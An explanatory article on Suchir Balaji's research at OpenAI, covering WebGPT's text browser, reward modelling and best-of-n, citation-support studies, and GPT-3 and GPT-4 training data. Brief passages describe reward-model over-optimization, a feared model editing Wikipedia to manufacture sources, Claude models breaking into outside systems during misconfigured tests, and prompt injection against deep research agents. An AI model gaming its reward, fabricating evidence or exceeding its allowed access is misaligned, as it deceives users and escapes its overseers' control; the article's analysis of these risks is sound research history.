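# Suchir Balaji's technical research at OpenAI, from WebGPT to his analysis of training data

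## 2020 to 2021: the problem WebGPT addressed and the browser it used

Suchir Balaji (1998–2024) was an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, from late 2020 until August 2024. He was one of four people who led WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. He later worked on the training data for GPT-4 and on the reasoning model o1, and after leaving he published an essay estimating how much of ChatGPT's output comes from its training data. Sources disagree about when he started at OpenAI, but 2020 is better supported than 2021. *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025) describes OpenAI as his first job out of college, which would suggest 2021, the year he graduated from the University of California, Berkeley. But Sharma's *Who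 was Suchir Balaji, OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco?* gives November 2020, and Balaji's own homepage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Whistleblower Found Dead*, dates his time there from 2020 to 2024.

### How language models learn

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who recruited Balaji, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a pretrained model's output looks like random web pages. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a model of this kind. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters,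 the numbers that training adjusts.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a model to answer questions, rather than produce more web pages, can fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. A model that imitates its examples is unlikely to do much better than they do, but learning from human preferences can overcome this limit. People pick the better of two outputs from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its scores to improve the first. An OpenAI team had used this method in 2020 to train models that summarize text.

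Neither pretraining nor imitation guarantees that a model's output is true. If a fact appears rarely in the training text, a fluent sentence with the wrong date may be about as probable as one with the right date. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI said it undertook the project because GPT-3 hallucinated about obscure real-world knowledge.

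Balaji's later work also needs the idea of entropy, the average unpredictability of a source, measured in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has zero. The same calculation applies to a language model's next token. Four equally likely candidates give 2 bits, and one near-certain candidate gives almost zero. In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) describes a bit as the measure of a single binary choice and cites Claude Shannon's estimate that English text carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The figure would be about 4.75 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, so English spelling and grammar remove most of the possible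 variation.

### Long answers that readers could not check

By 2021 language models could write a fluent paragraph in reply to an open-ended question, a task that researchers call long-form question answering. The usual test was ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations and other users vote on the replies. The highest-voted reply serves as the reference answer. GPT-3 could attempt these questions, but its answers came without sources, so a reader who doubted a sentence had to research it from scratch. This also made it hard to train the model to be accurate, because people had no practical way to judge which answers to reward.

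One remedy was to fetch relevant documents and have the model answer from them. Two systems from 2020, REALM and RAG, did this with a document finder that they trained along with the answering model. The finder turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, does the same with every passage in a collection, and favors the passages whose numbers best match the question's:

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)).

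Every step in this calculation is differentiable, meaning that a small change to the numbers changes the result smoothly. Standard training methods can therefore quickly adjust the finder and answerer together. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) point to two drawbacks: the method cannot use a search engine, which is not differentiable, and people find it harder to see how the system reached its answer.

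REALM and RAG also concentrated on questions with short answers. In 2021, Kalpesh Krishna, Aurko Roy and Mohit Iyyer applied a similar design to ELI5, and human judges preferred their best model's answers to Reddit's top answer only 23% of the time, where 50% would be parity. That was the figure for WebGPT to beat, but it is not a clean measure of what trained retrieval can do, because Krishna's system used much less computing power than even the smallest WebGPT model. Krishna and colleagues had also found that the existing automatic scores for long answers were not meaningful, so the WebGPT team used human judgments as its main measure.

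Nakano and colleagues trained a model to find documents using Microsoft's Bing, which already indexed a vast number of current pages. People use search engines well, so their actions could serve as training examples. Facebook AI Research had already published work on language models with search-engine access earlier in 2021, and other groups had trained programs to issue search queries or operate web browsers. WebGPT differed from this earlier work in the amount of human judgment used to train it and in the references that made this judgment feasible.

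### Who proposed it and who built it

The idea came from outside the project's leadership, which included Balaji. In their acknowledgments, Nakano and colleagues thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project. Both are researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Nakano and colleagues also thank Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader who co-founded Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models.

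Jacob Hilton, one of the four leaders, explained the motive in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. Hilton wanted to practice on a present-day problem that resembled the future one of controlling much more capable systems. The target was negligent falsehoods, Hilton's term for statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. Hilton also doubted that a team interested only in capability would have put nearly as much effort into human feedback. This is one leader's account, and Balaji may have had other reasons for joining.

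The WebGPT paper has 18 authors, with Reiichiro Nakano, Hilton and Balaji marked as equal contributors in random order. According to the contribution statement, these three and Schulman jointly led the project, developed the codebase, ran all the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper. Four other colleagues made key contributions to the code, and three built and supported the infrastructure for training and running the models. The paper does not break down the work among the four leaders, so it does not show which parts of the browser or the experiments were Balaji's.

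O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*, quotes a social media post written after Balaji's death in which Schulman called his contributions to WebGPT "essential" and wrote that "it wouldn't have succeeded without him." Schulman also described Balaji as an engineer who noticed subtle bugs and logical errors and had a knack for simple solutions. This was a tribute to someone Schulman had hired, so it may not be a measured assessment. But Schulman co-led the project and saw the work at first hand, and his praise is consistent with the equal credit the paper had given Balaji three years earlier.

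### One browsing episode

WebGPT's browser was text-only. When the model opened a page, a script fetched it and extracted the main content as plain text, numbering each link and replacing each image with a short description. The model had to reply with one of a fixed set of commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with its number | Opens the linked page |
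| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the current page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves to the written answer |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Stops without an answer |

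Any other output counted as an invalid action, which used up a turn and had no other effect.

Nakano and colleagues illustrate the process with someone who wants to train the neighborhood crows to bring gifts. The first command searches for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", the second opens a result from a birdwatching site, the third saves a sentence about crows giving gifts to humans, and the fourth returns to the search results. The model then receives a new block of text containing the question, the saved quotation, a list of the four past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position and the visible part of the results. The text also shows the number of actions left, 96, near the bottom, followed by a space for the next command.

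Each step starts with an empty context, so the model has only that summary to work with. If it opened a useful page ten steps ago and quoted nothing from it, all that remains is an entry in the list of actions. Quoting therefore collects evidence for the reader and is also the model's only way to keep what it has found.

Browsing stopped when the model issued an end command, ran out of actions or reached a limit on the total length of its quotations. If it had saved at least one quotation, it then received the question and the quotations, each with its page title and domain, and wrote the answer from those. The software accepted a quotation only if the words appeared on the page, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so WebGPT could not invent a quotation from a source, though it could still misread or distort the source.

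WebGPT could also rely heavily on a single source. For a randomly chosen test question about why society treats some words as "bad", the best WebGPT model saved five extracts from three websites. Its answer cites only two of the extracts, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

The browser had live access to the web during both training and use, and Nakano and colleagues considered the risks. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and training could reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. The browser allowed only Bing queries and clicks on existing links. For that reason, and because the models of the day were weak, the team judged the risk of live access very low. They also argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving those models web access.

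### Keeping the model from copying

The ELI5 questions and their best replies were already on the web, so a model with a search engine might find the Reddit thread and repeat the top answer, which its own answer would later be compared with. The team removed all search results and links that led to reddit.com or to quora.com, another question-and-answer site.

A second filter dealt with copies elsewhere. The browser displayed an error message in place of any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the reference answer, if there was one. For the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?", the filter blocks a page containing "train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts", which is exactly ten words, but allows a page titled "How to train crows to bring you gifts".

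This filter is a sensible test for verbatim copying but a weak one for anything else. It would miss a blog post that reworded the top Reddit answer, and a question shorter than ten words could never trigger it by itself. Much of the argument in Balaji's 2024 essay depends on the same difference between copying someone's words and using their information.

### The human data

GPT-3 could not operate the browser without further training because its pretraining had not taught it the command format. The team therefore paid people to answer questions in a graphical version of the same browser and recorded their actions as demonstrations. The team also collected comparisons, in which a person judged which of two answers to the same question was better. The team used the demonstrations to teach the model to browse, and later used the comparisons to improve its answers.

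Nakano and colleagues gathered 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each. That comes to roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,590 hours of comparisons, or a little over 5,100 hours in all. ELI5 supplied 92% of the demonstration questions and 98% of the comparison questions. The rest were mostly trivia, school science and questions people had written while trying out the model.

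Fifty-six contractors did this work, 10 hired through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. All went through a paid trial, and the team paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. The five most active contractors provided about half of the data, so what the model learned as "human preference" reflected their judgment to a large degree. If their tasks took the average time, each of them worked around 500 hours.

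To check consistency, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Two labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a labeler agreed with a researcher 74% of the time. When one person called a pair equal and the other did not, the team counted half an agreement. Choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement. Suppose that each pair has a better answer and that each labeler independently identifies it with probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. By this rough estimate, about one label in six is wrong, so the labels were usable but quite noisy for training a model.

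### Judging support instead of truth

The WebGPT team asked labelers to judge whether each claim in an answer was *supported*, meaning that it was common knowledge or backed by a reliable reference. A labeler could settle this by reading a few quoted passages, which was the practical reason for making the model cite sources. Asking labelers to decide what was true would have produced noisier labels. An ELI5 answer might make half a dozen claims about physics, law or history, and checking them properly takes expertise, even with a search engine. Two careful people could spend an hour each and reach different verdicts.

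In the full procedure, a labeler read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well supported and how relevant to the question each claim was. After doing the same for the second answer, the labeler compared the two on several criteria and gave an overall verdict. Labelers were told to give the most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer addressed the core question. For most of the project, they had to complete the detailed steps in only one comparison in ten, and training used only the final verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. The team also tried training on some of the finer annotations, but this did not significantly improve predictions of human preference.

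Checking whether a source supports a claim does not establish that the claim is true. A false claim passes the check if it appears on a respectable-looking page, and a true but obscure one fails if the model saved no quotation for it. The results therefore depend heavily on which sources count as reliable. OpenAI admitted that deciding this had involved difficult judgment calls and that the model had probably not picked up much of the nuance. The team also expected the method to weaken as models improved, because it rewards whatever evidence labelers find convincing, even when that evidence is one-sided. Nakano and colleagues already saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They suggested a possible remedy called debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim for a person to judge.

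## 2021: how WebGPT was trained and how well it answered

Nakano and colleagues used the demonstrations and comparisons in four methods: behavior cloning, reward modeling, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. They worked with GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Learning to browse and learning to score

OpenAI first trained WebGPT with behavior cloning. At each step of a human demonstration, the model received a text version of what the person had seen and learned to predict the person's next command. This taught it to search, quote and write an answer. But it learned to imitate whatever the person had done, whether or not that led to a good answer.

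The team tuned the number of passes through the demonstrations and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between behavior cloning and reinforcement learning. Without it, the comparison would have considerably overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning.

The reward model began as a copy of the behavior-cloned model. The team removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single score for a question, an answer and its references. Only differences between scores have a meaning. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer it is

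P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusted the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, counting a tie as half a preference for each answer. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

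The formula also works in reverse, which makes it possible to turn a preference rate p into a score difference:

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For example, labelers preferred the best 175B model to the plain behavior-cloned one 68% of the time, which corresponds to ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75 points. The conversion is approximate because the 68% is an average over many questions, and the difference between the models was larger on some than on others.

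### Two ways to use the scores

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The team used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that Schulman and others had published in 2017 and that limits how far each update can move a model. WebGPT browsed, wrote an answer and received a score, and PPO then made the actions behind better-than-expected scores more probable. The reward for an episode was

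reward model score − 0.02 × KL.

The KL term measures how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of the behavior-cloned model, added up over the episode. The penalty discourages this drift because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model that drifts far enough may produce answers that score well without being good. The team stopped training the 175B model at about 12 nats of drift (a nat is about 1.44 bits), where the penalty subtracts roughly 0.24 points from the reward.

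Browsing episodes are slow, so after each one the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations. The team tried this because the writing stage explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing stage, even though it took far fewer steps. The extra answers roughly doubled what the model learned from a given number of episodes.

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the model. The model answers the question n times, and the system keeps the answer with the highest reward model score. This multiplies the computation needed for every question. With n = 64 and a limit of 100 browsing actions per attempt, a single reply could involve up to 6,400 actions.

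### How well WebGPT answered

For the main evaluation, the team used behavior-cloned models with best-of-n sampling: best-of-4 for the 760M model, best-of-16 for the 13B and best-of-64 for the 175B. They left out reinforcement learning because it added little when combined with best-of-n.

Labelers preferred the 175B best-of-64 model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The model and the demonstrators used the same browser and supplied references, and the labelers followed the same detailed procedure as in the training comparisons. The lead is modest, 6 percentage points above an even split or about 0.24 on the reward scale, but a model trained only to imitate the demonstrators would not normally beat them. If scores simply add up, the plain behavior-cloned model was about 0.5 points below the demonstrators and would have won only around 37% of comparisons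 with them. By this rough estimate, selecting answers by human preference accounts for all of WebGPT's lead.

The same model beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the earlier system of Krishna and colleagues. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the team removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions and asked them simply which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful.

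The 69% figure is weaker evidence, though more striking. Without references, the contractors found it harder to check facts, and WebGPT's style may have revealed which answers were its own. Many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies, and people on that forum often want an original simplification, which the contractors were not asked to reward. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful.

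Both tests used questions much like the training questions. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Hilton had written with Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, was a less favorable test because its short questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. The best WebGPT model gave truthful answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both truthful and informative 54% of the time. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The largest GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of questions under one of the two prompts tested, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer.

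All three WebGPT models beat every GPT-3 model on both measures but remained below human performance. However, people scored WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automated metric. The team cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty. These counted as truthful but uninformative.

The quality of WebGPT's answers depended heavily on its sources, as two examples show. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true, a claim it took from an unreliable page.

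Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT also hallucinated less than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. WebGPT's remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

### Why selection beat reinforcement learning

Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons with plain behavior cloning, and reinforcement learning won 58%. In log-odds, those are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32. Both methods relied on the same kind of reward model, so the gap between them needs explaining.

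Best-of-64 has an advantage over reinforcement learning partly because 64 attempts use far more computing power than one. It can also follow many leads on the unpredictable web and judge them afterwards, whereas a model that answers once must commit to a search before seeing the results. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to tune, which best-of-n does not.

The reward model may be another cause. Optimizing hard for its scores eventually produces answers that score higher than they should, a problem called over-optimization. The comparisons came mostly from behavior-cloned and best-of-n models, so the reward model was trained on fewer of the odd answers that reinforcement learning might produce. The drift figures fit this explanation. Picking the best of 64 samples can move a model's output distribution by at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats, yet it gained more than twice as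 much as reinforcement learning, which moved it by about 12 nats. However, a poorly tuned training run could produce the same pattern.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues again suggested over-optimization as a reason, and added that reinforcement learning lowers the entropy of the model's output, which hurts exploration. For example, if the behavior-cloned model chooses equally among four search queries, the entropy is 2 bits. After reinforcement learning, it might choose one query 90% of the time and split the rest evenly, which is about 0.63 bits. In four attempts, the original model has a 68% chance of trying any particular query at least once. The new model's chance is 13% for each of the three less likely queries, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from.

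The WebGPT paper doesn't report how much entropy fell. Many reinforcement learning systems counter such a drop with an entropy bonus, but the WebGPT team relied on the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward the more varied output of the behavior-cloned model. They argued that an entropy bonus is somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one token into two interchangeable tokens would change the bonus without changing the text. Balaji's 2024 essay discusses what low entropy may imply about copying.

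### What more data would have bought

Human evaluations were slow and noisy, so the team measured the effects of scale with a second 175B reward model, trained on separate comparisons. This second model did not pick the answers, so it was less likely to share the errors of the model that did. The second model predicted human preference well for best-of-n, up to the 64 samples tested.

To estimate best-of-n cheaply, they drew N answers, ranked them by the original reward model and averaged the second model's scores. The answer ranked i-th from the bottom received the weight

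C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the probability that the answer would come out on top in a random group of n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

| What doubled | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.13 points in answer score |
| Parameters of the answering model | 0.09 points in answer score |
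| Comparisons | 1.8 percentage points in reward model accuracy |
| Parameters of the reward model | 0.4 percentage points in reward model accuracy |

A model that gains 0.13 points would win about 53% of comparisons with the earlier model. If the trend held far beyond the data, matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 would take nearly six doublings, or about 350,000 demonstrations. At 15 minutes each, those would take over 85,000 hours to produce. Best-of-64 needed no extra demonstrations but used more computing power on each question. Each additional sample helped less, however, and the team found that a moderate number of samples was best for a fixed computing budget.

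### One-sided evidence

Nakano and colleagues warned that models might cherry-pick convincing references. They also ran a test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrased skeptically, neutrally or as if the belief were true. Questions that assumed the belief was true tended to get more inaccurate answers, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The phrasing had no clear effect on whether answers endorsed or refuted the belief, and the larger models refuted it more often.

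The researchers also asked the behavior-cloned 175B model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture.

Later systems show one-sidedness on a larger scale. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial search and research tools on 168 debate questions, including "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements on both sides of the debate. Although one opposing sentence was enough to pass, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode failed, as did 94.8% from Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper. GPT-5's deep research mode also gave opposite one-sided answers when the researchers reversed the framing of a question. These results fit the WebGPT team's worry, but they do not show that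 rewards for convincing citations caused the one-sidedness. A general tendency to agree with the user would produce much the same results.

### Whether citations support the claims

WebGPT supplied quoted passages, but most later tools link to whole pages. Researchers have since checked how often those pages support what the tools write.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. More searching reduced the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

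Other estimates are higher. A benchmark summarized in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's deep research and 94% for Claude with search. Differences in method explain some of the spread. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so they may have checked some claims against a source that wasn't cited for them. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the language model judging it was uncertain.

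Measured support rates also depend on how much of each source is checked. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), checking only the beginning of a source inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for their relevance check. If they also did this when checking facts, their support rates are too low.

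Human judges have also found problems. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed assistants' answers about the news and reported significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Google's Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant, so the average doesn't describe any one assistant well.

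In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran the same companies' models on a fixed set of prompts. The citation right after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. Other cited pages supported some of the rest, but for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims matched only pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing it had retrieved, and these claims scored lowest for accuracy. A claim without a supporting citation is therefore not always invented, but readers can't easily tell which ones are.

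### Trust in cited answers

Nakano and colleagues expected citations to make WebGPT look more authoritative, which might lead people to rely on it too much even though it made fewer false statements than GPT-3. The best test of this is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a randomized experiment with 4,927 US participants. Reference links raised trust in AI-generated search results, even when the links were invalid or hallucinated, and by just as much.

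User votes support the same conclusion. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers and examined the citations in a sample of roughly 800 conversations. User preference was linked almost as strongly to irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as to supporting ones (0.285). This is a correlation, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes. Still, a reward model trained on votes like these, as in WebGPT's approach, could learn to favor irrelevant citations. WebGPT's labelers, unlike ordinary users, had instructions to check the citations.

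People can sometimes detect bad citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones, and trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Readers may notice at a glance that a random citation is out of place, but they have to open a plausible link to discover that it is invalid. If so, plausible but invalid citations do the most harm.

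### Live access and the agents that followed

Nakano and colleagues argued that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence of its safety should be before it is given live web access. They proposed tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

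Like WebGPT, OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, uses a language model that searches, clicks and scrolls, then writes an answer with links to its sources. But the two were trained quite differently. WebGPT learned to browse from human demonstrations, and its reward came from a model of human preferences. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a version of the reasoning model o3 that learned to browse through reinforcement learning. Another reasoning model graded its responses, using known answers for some tasks and rubrics for others. A known answer is harder to exploit than a preference score, though a model grading with a rubric can still be exploited to some extent.

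*SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) notes that some groups still fine-tune models to imitate examples before applying reinforcement learning. Its own method applies reinforcement learning directly to models that can already reason.

Deep research also kept some of WebGPT's restrictions. It cannot construct arbitrary web addresses, partly because a malicious page might otherwise trick it into sending private data to an attacker. In OpenAI's tests, such attacks, called prompt injections, succeeded in at most 0.51% of text-only cases after extra training and safeguards, though OpenAI expected real attacks to be more advanced. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a successor from July 2025 that combines deep research with a visual browser for carrying out tasks on websites and a terminal for running code.

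## 2022 to 2024: GPT-4's training data, ChatGPT and o1

ChatGPT grew partly out of WebGPT, but it launched in November 2022 without WebGPT's browser or citations. Schulman, who led its creation, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that after the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next one should hold a conversation, because people usually have follow-up questions and ambiguous questions sometimes need clarifying. The team built this version on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the start of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. It could browse, but the team gave browsing less emphasis because the model already contained so much knowledge.

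ChatGPT also drew on OpenAI's instruction-following models, which aimed to make a pretrained model answer a question instead of continuing the text. Work on these models was the company's main reinforcement learning effort at the time. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the same methods, and by Schulman's account people forgot about chat for a while. The chat team later mixed the instruction and chat training data. Schulman thought chat was the better-defined task because the people labeling data already had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

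By this account, WebGPT was ChatGPT's starting point but contributed little to what users saw at launch. Schulman does not mention Balaji in this part of the interview. Balaji was also connected to ChatGPT through pretraining data, which mattered more once the assistant answered from what it had learned in pretraining instead of from pages it had just read. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that after WebGPT, Balaji moved to organizing the huge datasets used to train GPT-4.

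### How developers prepare pretraining data

OpenAI has never published a full description of GPT-4's training data, but it published one for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes four kinds of work: finding sources, filtering them, removing duplicates, and deciding how often the model should see each source.

The largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed text. They added four smaller collections that they considered better: WebText2 (pages that Reddit users had linked to), two collections of books from the internet, and English Wikipedia.

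Most of Common Crawl is poor training material, such as menus, advertisements and spam. To filter it, the team trained a simple classifier to tell their better collections from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, then gave every page a score s between 0 and 1. They did not use a fixed cutoff. Instead they drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. The probability of keeping a page is therefore

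P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9).

A page that scores 1 always stays. The chance of staying falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. The randomness let in some pages unlike anything in the reference collections, but the classifier still favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and what Reddit users shared. This step therefore built a judgment about good writing into the model. Filtering and removing duplicates left 570 gigabytes.

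The web contains many near-copies of the same text, such as a news agency story on a hundred sites. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the team used a method called MinHash, which reduces each document to a few short fingerprints. The chance that two documents share a given fingerprint equals the proportion of their features they have in common, so near-copies match on most fingerprints. Removing near-copies shrank the data by about 10% on average. It also matters for copying, because a model memorizes a passage more easily if the passage appears many times in its training data.

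Last, the team decided how much of each source to use. They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than the 499 billion available, and did not sample the sources in proportion to their size.

| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Share of training mix | Average passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
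| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

The number of passes over a source is roughly its share multiplied by 300 billion and divided by its size. For Common Crawl that is 0.60 × 300 / 410, or 0.44, so GPT-3 was trained on less than half of it. For WebText2 the same calculation gives about 3.5, but the published figure is 2.9, and the paper does not explain the difference. On either figure, GPT-3 was trained on a typical WebText2 page six to eight times as often as on a typical Common Crawl page.

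Mistakes at this stage are expensive to fix. Brown and colleagues tried to remove GPT-3's test questions from its training data, but a bug left some in. By the time they found the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect on each test.

### Balaji's credits on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names Balaji twice, both times under pretraining. He is one of 36 people listed under "Data" and one of 24 under "Training run babysitting". He is not among the 18 core contributors to pretraining, most of whom are listed with a specific role. Among them, Qiming Yuan led dataset sourcing and processing, Wojciech Zaremba managed the dataset team, and Nick Ryder led architecture and data.

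Both lists that name Balaji are alphabetical, and neither shows who did what. The "Data" list also includes Schulman, whose main credit is for leading reinforcement learning and alignment, so being listed there doesn't necessarily mean someone worked on data full-time. Balaji's work could have included any of the tasks described above, from writing a web scraper to testing a data mixture on small models. The credits are consistent with press accounts that he gathered and organized data, but they don't show that he chose the sources or decided what OpenAI could use.

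"Babysitting" is an informal term for monitoring a training run. A large run occupies thousands of processors for weeks or months. Machines fail, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Someone has to notice, work out whether the cause is hardware, software or a bad batch of data, and often restart from a saved copy of the model. This work would have suited Balaji, whom Schulman praised for spotting subtle bugs.

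It helps to know what a healthy run should look like. The GPT-4 team trained smaller models with at most 1/10,000 of the computing power and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the computing power used in training, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and it corresponds to the entropy of the text. The team made its prediction shortly after the main run began, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it. The report does not list Balaji among the people who worked on optimization or on predicting capabilities.

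### What is known about GPT-4's data

The GPT-4 report has no table like GPT-3's. It describes the data as a combination of publicly available material, such as internet data, and material licensed from other companies. OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. *OpenAI* (2024), an assessment of GPT-4's transparency by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company no points for disclosure of the data's size, sources, copyright status or licenses. But it gave OpenAI a point for describing a filter that used classifiers and a word list to remove erotic text.

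According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data. Parts of BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, got in by accident, even though OpenAI had more experience and money than when it trained GPT-3. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

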